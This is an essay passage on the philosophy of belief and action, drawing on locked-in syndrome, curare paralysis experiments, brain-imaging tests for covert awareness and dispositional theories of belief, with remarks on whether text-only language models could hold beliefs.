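# Belief without action: paralysis, locked-in syndrome and imagined thinkers who never act

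## The cases and the question they bear on

Philosophers use "belief" to mean a state of taking something to be true. A person can keep a belief while asleep or busy with other things, and at any given moment people are not thinking about most of what they believe. Beliefs also help explain behaviour. A man who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella if he wants to stay dry. Some philosophers go further and hold that to believe something is, at least in part, to be ready to act on it. Paralysed patients and imagined beings that think but could never move are the natural tests of that claim. Such imagined beings have also lately come up in a newer dispute over whether language models, the computer programs behind chatbots, can think or believe anything.

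Julia Tavalaro was 31 when two strokes, a few days apart, put her in a coma in August 1966. She woke months, perhaps a year, later in a New York hospital for the chronically ill, unable to speak or to move her arms and legs. Meyer (1995), in *Julia Understands Everything*, pieced her story together from medical records, the memories of family and carers, and 450 hours of conversation in which Tavalaro chose letters with her eyes as a visitor pointed along a board. One day her mother led in a girl of about two. Tavalaro recognised her at once as her daughter Judy, whom she had last seen at fourteen months. She wanted to point, to shout that the child was hers, and to reach up and hold her, but her head moved so slightly that nobody saw it.

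Tavalaro plainly believed that the girl was her daughter, Judy, and she could do almost nothing about it. Her case shows something about belief, though it is a less pure example of belief without action than it looks. She could still cry, and during the visit she choked back her sobs so as not to frighten the child further, so a belief was already guiding her conduct in a small way. At other times she bit a nurse, and pushed her own head under a pillow in the hope of suffocating. But she could not point, speak or embrace Judy, which were the actions her belief called for. It is also uncertain how long she lay aware and unrecognised. Estimates run from one year to nine, and she, her psychologist and others on the staff said six.

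### Evidence for belief and the nature of belief

During those years someone at the hospital examined Tavalaro, pricked her with a pin and gave her commands. She grimaced and moved her head as far as she could, but the examiner wrote that she could not communicate and recommended little beyond keeping her comfortable. Her carers called her "the vegetable", according to the Kirkus review of her memoir, *Look Up for Yes* (1997). Her sister Joan worked out a code of blinks with her but failed to convince most of the doctors. Then, possibly in the mid-1970s, a speech therapist named Arlene Kraat saw her eyes move, asked her to blink twice, and recited the alphabet until she blinked at J, the first letter of her name. Some patients are recognised as conscious sooner. Rush University Medical Center's *Life After Locked-In* describes a neurosurgeon who asked a woman to lift an arm and saw no movement,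 then opened her eyelids and told her to look up, which she did immediately.

Tavalaro already had beliefs before Kraat arrived, and her blinks gave Kraat evidence of a mind that had been at work all along. One night, early on, Tavalaro saw a shape with a winking red eye at the foot of her bed and took it for the devil. A nurse shone a torch on her face, saw that her eyes were wide open, and moved on to the next bed. In daylight, Tavalaro saw that the shape was a machine with two dials and a blinking light. She had formed a belief and then corrected it, without the nurse noticing either.

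Whether action is evidence for belief is therefore a separate question from whether action is part of what belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) places the philosophical disagreement in the second question. If a person acts as though something were so, that is normally good evidence that she believes it. Philosophers disagree about whether being disposed to act that way is what believing consists in or only an outward sign of it. Tavalaro's doctors and nurses saw no signs of a mind and concluded that there was none. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make and matters more with machines. It is to reason that because belief can exist without signs, it may exist in a particular case where there are none.

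### Three strengths of the action requirement

Much of this debate depends on what "disposed" means. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes a disposition in general form as a conditional statement that if condition C holds, object O will enter state S, or is likely to. Dry salt in a jar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Dispositions can concern inner events as well as outward ones. A woman who believes that there is beer in her fridge is disposed to go there when she wants one, and also to feel surprise if she finds none. For this debate, the action requirement has to mean outward action. If silent acts such as counting or deciding also qualify, then Tavalaro acted all day long and her case doesn't test the requirement.

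The strictest version of the requirement is that a thinker believes something only while acting on it. Cases of paralysis aren't needed to refute this, because people keep their beliefs while they sleep.

A more moderate requirement is that the thinker be disposed to act now. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave an influential version in 1984, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes. On his formula, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, along with the rest of what one believes, were true. Tavalaro wanted to hold her daughter, so on Stalnaker's formula, if she believed this girl was her daughter, she should have been disposed to reach out to her. She would have reached out if commands from her upper brain had got through to her spinal cord, but the strokes had damaged her pons, the part of the brain stem that those commands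 pass through.

"If she were not paralysed" supposes a bigger change than "if she were awake". The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the recently paralysed person among the standard objections to simple accounts of belief as a disposition to behave. An account that leaves out the condition about paralysis wrongly implies that the patient lacks the belief, but one that includes it, along with every other condition that might keep a belief from showing, becomes unwieldy. Schwitzgebel accepts loose conditions here and treats physical incapacity as an excuse, so the patient's failure to show the disposition does not count against her having the belief.

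The past-action requirement is the claim that a thinker can believe only if it, or its kind, has a history of acting. Tavalaro easily meets it because she had already lived 31 years of ordinary life. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, formulates a similar thesis about the senses, on which anyone who thinks at a given time must have been able to sense at that time or earlier. He distinguishes this from requiring a sensory capacity in the present, and points out that the version that includes the past plausibly lets a person lose her senses and keep the thoughts that grew out of them. The past-action requirement plausibly lets a person lose movement and keep her beliefs in the same way. His thesis has no counterpart to the clause about kinds, which is meant to cover people who have never moved but whose ancestors did.

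Some theories explain why the past could matter even if two thinkers are alike today. They hold that a mental state represents something because it has a certain function, and that it has this function because evolution or learning shaped it for that role. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, two states could then have exactly the same causes and effects now and still differ in function. A thinker might also be ready to act without any history of acting, as with a body assembled this morning.

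### What each case takes away

Tavalaro's condition, locked-in syndrome, is near-total paralysis in which the patient remains conscious. It follows damage to the brain stem, and EBSCO's *Locked-in syndrome* notes that most patients can move only their eyes. Patients still perceive and have wishes, and they acted throughout their lives before the paralysis.

A patient in the completely locked-in state can no longer control even her eyes, so she cannot answer questions by blinking. Anyone who wants to know what she thinks has to record her brain activity. She does, however, have a history of acting from before she was paralysed.

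A person paralysed from birth lacks that past. Tavalaro had fed her daughter, rocked her and carried her to be changed, whereas someone who has never moved has learned what reaching and carrying are, if at all, by watching others. This person still belongs to a species whose brains evolved in moving bodies. Under a past-action requirement, they can have beliefs if the requirement includes the clause about kinds, but not otherwise. That gives anyone who favours the requirement a strong reason to keep the clause.

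The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, beings who perceive, think and want but are by nature incapable of behaviour. No injury prevents them from acting, so no repair would enable them to act, and other members of their kind do not act either. Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no imagery.

The brain in a vat, an imagined brain kept alive without a body, is harder to classify. A computer supplies its inputs and responds to its outputs, so when the brain sends the command to raise an arm, it receives the sight and feel of an arm going up. The brain has no ordinary effect on its surroundings, but it still sends commands and receives results. It also matters whether someone removed the brain from a living person last week or grew it in the vat.

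### What follows from a believer who cannot act

The argument that these cases support is short:

1. Tavalaro believes that the child is her daughter.
2. She cannot act on that belief.
3. So a thinker can believe something without being able to act on it.

The second premise is only roughly true of Tavalaro, because she held back sobs. It is strictly true of a patient in the completely locked-in state, but the first premise is then harder to establish because the patient cannot spell out her thoughts on a letter board. Both premises are true of the Weather Watchers by stipulation, so the dispute is about whether the stipulation makes sense. The debate needs several cases because the evidence of belief gets weaker as the inability to act becomes more complete, and no single case offers both in full.

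If the argument works, it answers someone who reasons that belief requires the ability to act, that a certain system cannot act, and that the system therefore has no beliefs. Tavalaro's case shows that the first premise is false as stated, so the reasoning fails. The conclusion may still be true. Stones cannot act either, and Tavalaro's case does not make it more likely that they have beliefs.

Chalmers responds to the objection that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. He argues that pure thinkers are possible, so thought does not require senses, and adds that the same arguments would work against the claim that thought requires both sensing and moving. He does not conclude that language models think. Other objections, such as that thought requires biology or that the models lack communicative intent, would still need separate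 treatment.

The argument is also limited because our confidence in the first premise comes from facts that have nothing to do with Tavalaro's paralysis. She later described the visit on her letter board. Well before any therapist took an interest in her, tears ran down her face when her husband told her that his brother had died. She had a human brain, the upper part of which the strokes had largely spared, and she had talked and acted like everyone else for three decades. A system that resembles her only in being unable to act provides none of this evidence, so anyone who credits it with beliefs needs other evidence.

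Her case also doesn't refute the two weaker forms of the requirement, because she had acted in the past and was arguably still disposed to act. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, observe that nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. A critic who says that a machine has no such dispositions is therefore appealing to something those theories share, and the case of a woman who would have moved if she could doesn't answer that objection.

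### Text-only models

A text-only model is a language model that takes in and produces only text, and has no tools, camera or body. Like other language models, it is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers train one. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. In the first phase, developers train it on a body of text that often contains trillions of words, adjusting the weights little by little to improve its predictions. Given "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. After this phase, the model can continue any passage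 plausibly but is poor at conversation. In the second phase, people or other AI systems rate its responses, and developers train it further to produce the kind that earned high ratings. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses the ratings as a reward.

Leading systems in 2026 also take in images, and developers connect them to tools and databases so that they can carry out multi-step tasks. The text-only model is a limiting case, chosen because it has so little besides words. If even this model could hold beliefs, the lack of a body would not rule out belief in the better-equipped systems, and those systems might hold beliefs even if the text-only model could not. Chalmers points out that a language model has inputs and outputs, while a pure thinker has neither, so the comparison with paralysed patients depends on whether producing text is a way of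 acting.

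## What people who cannot move can still think

### What the lesion cuts and what it spares

The fibres that Tavalaro's strokes damaged run from the cortex through the front of the pons to the spinal cord and the nerves of the face, tongue and throat. A stroke that destroys the front of the pons on both sides cuts those fibres, and the patient can no longer move her limbs or speak. Most of the fibres that bring sensation up to the brain lie further back, as do the cells that keep a person awake, so the same stroke can spare both. The centres for looking up and down are higher, in the midbrain, so a patient who can't look sideways can often still look up.

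The neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner defined locked-in syndrome in 1966, the year of Tavalaro's strokes. In 1979 Bauer, Gerstenbrand and Rumpl divided it into three forms, a classification doctors still use. According to *Diffusion tensor imaging reveals diffuse white matter injuries in locked-in syndrome patients*, patients with the classical form can blink and look up and down but cannot make any other voluntary movement. Patients with the incomplete form can make some other voluntary movements, and those with the total form cannot move even their eyes. Tavalaro could turn her head a little and bite, so she had the incomplete form.

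Locked-in syndrome is usually caused by a blocked or bleeding artery, though injuries, tumours and very low blood pressure can do the same damage. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* lists the signs that the American Congress of Rehabilitation Medicine recommends for diagnosis, which include preserved basic cognitive abilities and communication mainly through eye movements or blinks. A patient can meet those criteria only after she has answered someone. Patients with the total form can't answer, so their doctors need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to establish that they are conscious. Psychologists have tested only patients who could reply, which limits what anyone can know about thinking in locked-in syndrome.

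People who cannot move can still do well on tests of thinking. Researchers adapted psychological tests so that patients could answer with their eyes, and gave them to ten people between one and six years after their brain damage. The tests covered short-term and long-term memory, attention, executive functions such as planning, the sounds and meanings of words, and verbal intelligence. None of the patients showed a loss of verbal intelligence, but five had trouble with one or more of the other tests. Three of the five had further damage in the cortex or thalamus that could explain it, and the other two showed only weakness or signs of tiredness on one or two tasks. The researchers also followed a patient with damage to the brain stem alone, starting two months after the stroke, and found that the patient's cognition was good by the sixth month.

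These results are evidence of belief as well as consciousness. Either can occur without the other, since a sleeper has beliefs without being conscious of anything, and a dazed patient might feel pain while believing very little. But someone who answers a vocabulary test with eye movements and keeps choosing the right meanings believes that the words have those meanings. If she then recalls what the examiner told her half an hour earlier, she also has a belief about what he said. A doctor who only pricked her with a pin could not have discovered either belief.

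Not every locked-in patient fits the picture of an intact mind cut off from the body, though. The American criteria don't cover damage elsewhere in the brain, and *Diffusion tensor imaging* found injuries scattered through the white matter, the brain's wiring. Conson and colleagues reported in 2008 that locked-in patients were also impaired at motor imagery, or imagining movements of their own bodies. If they are right, losing movement may take away a fairly narrow part of thought. This matters in practice because the most common way to look for thought in unresponsive patients is to ask them to imagine a movement.

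### Awake under curare

If stroke patients seem an unfair test, there is also evidence from healthy people paralysed by a drug for an hour or so. Curare, a hunting poison from Central and South America, blocks signals from nerves to muscles. Anaesthetists began to use it in the 1930s, and some believed it also sedated patients and used it in operations with only a local anaesthetic or none. Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, the notes to a podcast by physicians, describes how the anaesthetist Scott Smith tested that belief on himself on 10 January 1946.

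The infusion began at 2:11 p.m. Smith had agreed with his colleagues to talk for as long as he could and then signal with whatever muscles still worked. By 2:20 he could no longer speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers. When his colleagues asked, he signalled that he was awake and didn't need a breathing tube. They gave him more of the drug. At 2:26 he could not open his eyes or breathe without help, but he could still feel pain and answer questions correctly. Over the next twenty minutes he lost all voluntary movement. His colleagues put in the tube at 2:45 and began to reverse the drug at 2:51, and by six o'clock he felt weak but more or less normal. Thirty years later he told an interviewer that he had felt as if he were drowning, and that the few seconds it took to insert the tube had seemed unusually long.

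In 1947, Smith, Brown, Toman and Goodman published an experiment in which Smith was paralysed with curare to find out whether the drug sedates. He kept answering questions correctly after he lost his speech, and he later remembered wanting air while he couldn't move at all. This is also evidence against the theory of John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, who proposed early in the twentieth century that thinking is talking to oneself with movements of the tongue and larynx too small to see. If Watson were right, Smith's thinking should have faded as his speech muscles weakened and ended when they stopped working.

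The evidence for the last twenty minutes is weaker than for the first fifteen, because Smith could no longer twitch to answer and we have only his memory. Later experimenters got round this by inflating a blood-pressure cuff on one arm before giving the drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the volunteer can signal with that hand for twenty or thirty minutes. Higher Plane of Anesthesia's blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes a 2015 experiment in which Schuller and colleagues paralysed ten people who worked in anaesthesia. They answered questions with hand signals throughout. One of the two drugs made the whole body feel heavy, whereas the other felt like lying comfortably at rest. Anxiety was common, and one volunteer expected to die. The volunteers weren't completely paralysed, since they could move one hand, but the drug had reached the tongue and throat, the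 muscles that Watson's theory was about.

Watson was right that the speech muscles can be active while people think. Endicott (2024) reviews the evidence in *Inner speech and the body error theory*. The psychologist Alexander Sokolov put a sensor on students' tongues and recorded tiny movements while they did sums, read silently or listened to a text. Frank McGuigan and Andrew Dollins found that people's lips became active when they read the letter P, which is pronounced with the lips, and that their tongues became active for T. Endicott proposes that the brain mixes signals from these movements with quiet sounds such as breathing, and that people experience the mixture as a voice in the head. The theory is about that experience, which many people never have, and Endicott leaves open what form the thoughts behind it take in the brain. Small movements of the speech muscles may therefore affect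 how thinking feels to some people, even though Smith's experiment counts heavily against the idea that thinking consists of these movements.

Curare also leaves the brain able to send commands for movement. In another experiment, fully paralysed volunteers tried to grip with a hand that could not close. Their heart rates rose by 7 to 15 beats a minute and their blood pressure by 20 to 32 millimetres of mercury, about as much as when they had gripped something before the drug. Smith's result therefore counts against the theory that thinking requires muscle activity, but not against the theory that it requires only the brain's commands for movement.

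Smith's case supports a modest but fairly secure conclusion, that a person can believe something while unable to move. He thought he was short of air when none of his muscles could have shown it. But like Tavalaro, he had acted throughout his earlier life and would have acted if he could, so both cases are compatible with the view that belief is readiness to act.

### Why a measure of awareness is not enough

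A test that could detect a mind in Smith's condition without needing a reply would be useful. Anaesthetists use monitors that turn the EEG into a number between 0 and 100, with low numbers indicating deep anaesthesia. In 2003 three researchers paralysed themselves while awake and watched how the number changed. According to Higher Plane of Anesthesia, their lowest readings ranged from 9 to 64, so at least one of them had a reading that would normally indicate deep anaesthesia while fully alert.

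The problem extends beyond one product. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, compared recordings from six healthy volunteers in three conditions: awake and able to move, awake and completely paralysed, and deeply sedated and paralysed. A good measure of awareness should give the same result in the first two and a different one in the third. The researchers trained a computer program to tell ordinary wakefulness from sedation, and it did so almost perfectly with several measures. But when it used Lempel–Ziv complexity, a popular measure of how varied the signal is, it classed every five-second stretch from the awake but paralysed volunteers as unaware. Electrical activity from muscles had contaminated the EEG, and the program had learned to treat its absence as a lack of awareness.

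The program did much better with alpha power, the strength of brain waves at around ten cycles a second, recognising 93 per cent of the stretches correctly. With only six volunteers, the confidence interval is wide, from 44 to 97 per cent. Halder and colleagues could not confirm that the sedated volunteers were unconscious, although none of the six later remembered anything from that period.

Even a perfect measure of this kind would show only that a patient was aware, not what she believed. Her alpha waves might be equally strong whether she thought it was Tuesday or Wednesday. To learn anything about her beliefs, researchers have to get her to do a mental task that depends on understanding.

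### Instructions carried out in thought

By 2005 researchers had seen the brain's language networks respond to speech in minimally conscious patients, who show slight or intermittent signs of awareness. *Can she hear me?* recounts that these responses resembled those of healthy people. But a brain can process speech to some extent without the person understanding it. So in 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues gave a patient instructions to test whether the patient understood them.

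*Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe head injury. Patients in that state open their eyes and have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. The researchers put her in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through the rooms of her home at others. Imagining tennis normally engages an area involved in preparing movement, while imagining the walk engages areas that people use to find their way around. Her brain showed each pattern when she was asked to imagine the matching activity, much as healthy volunteers' brains did.

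Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity without any decision on her part. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted the full half-minute, until they told her to rest, and that the response to a single word doesn't normally last that long. Healthy volunteers who heard sentences that mentioned tennis but gave no instruction did not produce the pattern. This is a good reply. The woman seems to have grasped the request and kept it in mind, though the reply doesn't settle how much she understood of her situation.

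In 2010, Monti and colleagues tried the method on 54 patients, 23 diagnosed as vegetative and 31 as minimally conscious. Five produced the tennis pattern on request, and four of those also produced the pattern for the walk. The researchers then asked one patient six simple questions about his life, which he was to answer by imagining tennis for "yes" and the walk for "no". They asked, for instance, whether his father's name was Alexander, and later whether it was Thomas. He answered five questions correctly, and to the sixth his brain showed almost no response of either kind.

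Guessing would produce five right answers in a row about one time in 32. Each answer also required a sustained and recognisable pattern of brain activity, so the result does not rest on those odds alone. This is the clearest case of belief in this line of research. The woman in the 2006 experiment showed that she understood some words and could follow an instruction, which surely involves believing something, but it is hard to say what. Monti's patient believed that his father was called Alexander. He had presumably believed it through the years when nobody could ask him, and he still had no way to say so outside the scanner. If imagining on request is a kind of action, he could still act, though no one at his bedside could have seen it.

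### How common it is, and how often the tests go wrong

Five patients in 54 is a small number from a small study. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data collected at six centres in several countries between 2006 and 2023. "Cognitive motor dissociation" is the medical term for following commands covertly while showing no outward response to them. Staff first examined each of 353 adults at the bedside with a standard scale. Within a week they also tested them with fMRI, EEG or both, asking them, for example, to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. Of the 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 responded in the scanner or on the EEG, which is about 25 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent in earlier studies.

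Just over half of those 60 had already shown some other sign of consciousness, such as following an object with their eyes. The rest had been diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state, and the test contradicted their doctors' view that they were not conscious. The patients who responded were younger on average than those who did not, and were more likely to have had a head injury rather than a stroke or cardiac arrest.

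Failing the brain tests is very weak evidence that a patient cannot understand. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could visibly respond to commands or speak intelligibly, and only 43 of them passed. When the centres tried their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, between 70 and 100 per cent passed. The tasks require minutes of steady concentration from people who may be exhausted or drifting in and out of awareness, and Conson's finding suggests that some patients who understand may be poor at imagining movement. Nobody can say how many of the 181 unresponsive patients who failed could nevertheless understand.

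Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and see an answer in random variation. The centres set their thresholds high to prevent this, but they counted a patient as responding if either fMRI or EEG gave a positive result, which made a false positive more likely for anyone who took both tests. If each test wrongly passed one patient in twenty, testing all 241 patients once would produce about 12 false positives, and testing them all both ways would produce about 23. Sixty patients passed, well above either number. But the one-in-twenty rate is only an assumption, and there are signs that the methods don't all measure the same thing. The proportion of patients who passed ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, and fMRI and EEG results agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

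*False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (2026) tests how often published methods of analysing EEG wrongly find that a patient is following a command. It runs them on recordings from patients who had been given no study command, so any positive result is a mistake. The paper gives two reasons for this check. One well-known result on imagined movement depended on treating repeated trials within the same block as independent, although a patient's state can drift and make neighbouring trials alike. A common statistical test also exaggerates how far the results differ from chance. These are reasons to be careful with a single positive EEG, especially after several attempts. They have less force when a patient uses a code to answer questions correctly, such as what his father's name is, because random variation is unlikely to produce correct answers.

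Researchers can use film to test for thought without asking patients to follow instructions. Naci and colleagues (2014) showed healthy people a short version of Alfred Hitchcock's *Bang! You're Dead*, in which a small boy carries around a loaded revolver that he thinks is a toy. Activity in the viewers' frontal and parietal lobes rose and fell together as the plot developed, and the researchers could predict it from how demanding the scenes were and how suspenseful viewers found them. They then showed the film to two patients who gave no behavioural response. In one of them, who had been unresponsive for sixteen years, the activity followed the same course as in the healthy viewers.

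The film experiment needs no motor imagery, code or willingness to cooperate. It is also relevant to belief, because the suspense depends on knowing something the boy doesn't. A viewer who didn't believe the gun was loaded, or didn't see that the boy thought otherwise, would have little reason to be gripped. But the researchers inferred this from a similarity in brain activity between the patient and other viewers. Unlike Monti's patient, the man watching Hitchcock gave no answer that researchers could check. His brain activity is good evidence that he followed the story, but much weaker evidence for any particular belief about it.

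### When no movement is left

Unresponsive patients after a head injury often still move, but nobody takes the movements for a response. People in the completely locked-in state make no voluntary movements. Many of them have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Such a patient may communicate with her eyes for years before losing control of them too. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, point out that the loss of eye movement prevents others from even detecting that a patient is conscious. A BCI, or brain–computer interface, turns recorded brain activity into a signal such as "yes" or "no".

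In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer reviewed attempts to train 35 severely ill patients to use brain-computer interfaces. Patients with some remaining movement could learn to use them, and the severity of their paralysis made little difference. None of the seven completely locked-in patients succeeded. Kübler and Birbaumer suggested that this was because goal-directed thinking dies out when wishes never have any effect.

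The hypothesis that completely locked-in patients eventually stop forming wishes and intentions comes from research on learning. If a rat presses a lever and food stops arriving, it presses less and less and finally gives up, which psychologists call extinction. A completely locked-in patient wants a pillow moved, and nobody moves it. When a nurse does turn her, it happens on the nurse's schedule, regardless of what the patient wanted. According to the hypothesis, after thousands of such disappointments she stops wanting or intending anything. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (2024) presents a more detailed model, in which experience links a situation, a response and the effect of that response. The paper proposes that the effect also influences the person's internal state, so a patient whose responses have no effects loses that influence too. Birbaumer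 (2024), in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, combines learning theory with a motor theory of thinking and emotion to explain why attempts at communication succeed or fail. Unlike Watson's theory, the extinction hypothesis can't be dismissed by citing an hour under curare, because it concerns what happens after months or years.

The evidence for a loss of will was thin. Seven people failed to control a machine, but they may have failed for other reasons. ALS can damage parts of the brain that have nothing to do with movement. A patient who can't move her eyes may see badly, and one who can't signal may sleep through half of the training without anyone noticing. Patients who obey commands at the bedside also fail brain tests at a high rate, so a failed test proves little. Any patients who had lost their will were also, by definition, unable to describe the loss.

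In 2017 a group including Ujwal Chaudhary and Birbaumer challenged the pessimistic view, reporting that four completely locked-in patients had answered yes-or-no questions correctly about 70 per cent of the time. The group read the answers from changes in blood oxygen, which sensors measured by shining near-infrared light through the skull. Martin Spüler, a computer scientist, reanalysed the data and found no support for the claim. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper in 2019 after a dispute over its data and analysis. The paper therefore can't count as evidence that these patients communicated, but its retraction doesn't show that they couldn't think.

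Stronger evidence came from an implant in a man with ALS, described in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022). After he lost the ability to communicate with his eyes, surgeons placed two arrays of 64 electrodes each in the parts of his cortex that control movement. For nearly three months, the researchers asked him to attempt or imagine movements and got nothing they could use. They then let him hear his own brain activity as a tone that rose when the chosen nerve cells fired faster and fell when they fired more slowly. He learned to match it to a target tone, and after that he could hold it high for "yes" and low for "no".

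He could spell with these two signals. A computer read out groups of letters, he accepted one group, and the computer read out the letters in it. As *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* explains, he had to select each group and each letter twice, the second time to confirm it. He averaged about one character a minute, so a short sentence could take half an hour. He tried on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them. He asked for goulash soup and for a rock album played loud. He invited his young son to watch a Disney film with him, told the boy that he loved him, and complained that people didn't put gel on his eye often enough.

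The sentences make this result more reliable than the one from 2017. Right answers to yes-or-no questions have to be more frequent than chance would produce, and a statistical mistake can make chance results look like real answers. Such a mistake wouldn't produce a request for goulash. The messages are also much better evidence of belief than any scan. To ask for more gel, the man had to believe that his eye was dry, that gel would help, and that his carers were using too little. He had to remember that he had a son who might like the film. Nobody could have known that he believed these things until he spelled them out, and he couldn't have shown it by moving.

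Chaudhary and colleagues studied only one patient, and on most of the days he tried to communicate, he produced nothing that anyone could read. His case is also a limited test of Kübler and Birbaumer's hypothesis, because he got his implant soon after losing the last control of his eyes and so had not spent years without any effect on the people around him. His case shows that a person can enter the completely locked-in state with his wishes and beliefs in order, but not that those wishes and beliefs would have lasted ten years without the implant.

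Head-injured patients provide some evidence that the ability to think towards a goal does not die out quickly once nobody responds. In the large study by Bodien and colleagues, the unresponsive patients who covertly followed commands had typically been injured 10.7 months before the test, compared with 4.3 months for those who did not. The man in the film experiment had been unresponsive for sixteen years. But these patients were survivors, perhaps with the most resilient brains, and possibly none was as completely cut off as someone with late ALS. The ability could still die out slowly in some patients.

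If the hypothesis is right, a patient could stop wanting things and planning to get them. She might still believe that it was night, that the voice in the corridor was her sister's, and that no one was going to come. The hypothesis seems to need a belief like the last one, or at least something similar that she has learned, to explain why she gave up. If her beliefs faded too, that would mean that human thinking needs results to keep it going, but not that her beliefs had consisted in readiness to act while she still had them. People paralysed from birth would be a further test, because they never had those results.

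## Belief as readiness to act

A woman in the completely locked-in state lies near a window. She feels cold air on her face and hears the traffic more loudly than usual, so she believes that the window is open, and she wants it shut. A year ago she would have shut it or asked someone else to, but now she can do neither. Her case seems to refute the view that to believe something is to be ready to act on it, though the philosophers who developed that view knew that people often believe things and do nothing, and still had good reasons for holding it.

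### The case for tying belief to action

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the idea its modern form in a 1926 paper on probability. He proposed to measure how strongly a person believes something by how far they are prepared to act on it. He rejected measuring the feeling of conviction because people have hardly any feeling about the things they are surest of. For example, people walk across a floor without any strong feeling that it will hold.

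His example is a traveller who thinks he is on the right road but isn't sure. He sees a man some way off across the fields who would know, and he has to decide whether to walk over and ask. Let r be the value to him of ending up in the right place, w the value of ending up in the wrong one, and c the cost of the walk. If he asks, he can count on r − c. If he carries on, and his confidence that the road is right is p, he can expect pr + (1 − p)w. At the greatest distance he would be willing to walk, the two amounts are equal, which gives

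p = 1 − c / (r − w).

Suppose the right place is worth 10 to him and the wrong one is worth 0. If the most inconvenience he would accept from a walk is 2 on the same scale, he is 80 per cent confident.

A healthy woman who thinks she has left a window open shows how confident she is by how much trouble she would take to check. A locked-in patient takes none, and entering zero trouble in Ramsey's formula would give the absurd result that the patient is completely certain of everything. Ramsey answered this problem by comparing belief to poison. Arsenic is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if nobody ever does, and a belief likewise need only be something that would lead to action in suitable circumstances.

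A few years later his friend Richard Braithwaite turned the measure into a definition. On Braithwaite's account, to believe something is to have it in mind and be ready to act as if it were true. This readiness separates belief from imagination. If two people in bed picture the same open window in the same detail, one because she believes it is open and the other because she is making up a story, only the first has a reason to get up and close it.

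Action also seems a better guide to belief than words when the two conflict. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel holds that this person judges the races equal but only partly believes it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* uses conflicts of this kind to defend an account of belief based on action. Opponents of this account reserve the word "belief" for states that respond to evidence or combine properly with other states in reasoning, but many states that everyone calls beliefs do these things badly.

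The view is also attractive because it doesn't require a believer to have any particular internal structure. People credit dogs and infants with beliefs without knowing how their brains store them. *AI Wellbeing* makes a similar point, that we could plausibly recognise the beliefs and desires of visitors from another planet while knowing little about their inner workings.

### Why belief and desire come as a pair

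A belief by itself doesn't lead to any particular action. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm made this point in 1957 with an example that Schwitzgebel repeats. Geronimo believes his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to collect her only if he wants to and has some idea of how to get there. Similarly, someone who believes the window is open but likes the cold will stay where she is.

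Defining desire as a disposition to act has the same problem. The philosopher Ned Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that wanting something can't simply be a disposition to do whatever would bring it about, because the person may not know what that is. A woman who wants the window shut has no tendency to press the button that shuts it if she thinks the button rings for tea.

Stalnaker therefore defined belief and desire together in his book *Inquiry* (1984). He defined belief by what would satisfy the believer's desires, and desire by reference to beliefs. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. These definitions are circular, but this is no more of a problem than having two equations with two unknowns. *AI Wellbeing* explains that one has to look at everything a being is disposed to do and ask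 whether those dispositions fit a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

A single action usually fits several combinations of belief and desire. A woman who turns the window handle to the left may believe that the window is open and want it shut. Or she may believe that it is shut, want it open, and have forgotten which way the handle turns. What she does next will usually settle the matter, since in the first case she will be pleased with the result and in the second she will try the handle again. The locked-in patient does nothing that could settle it, and if she really has no dispositions to act, no combination of beliefs and desires fits her better than any other. She would then lose her belief about the window and every other belief that Stalnaker's definition covers.

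### Putnam's super-spartans

The best-known attack on defining the mind by behaviour is Hilary Putnam's argument about pain in *Brains and Behavior* (1965), a paper he first read in 1961. He was arguing against logical behaviourism, the view that statements about the mind are statements about actual and possible behaviour. By then most defenders had retreated to the weaker claim that the meaning of a word like "pain" guarantees at least some connection with behaviour. Putnam wanted to refute that claim too.

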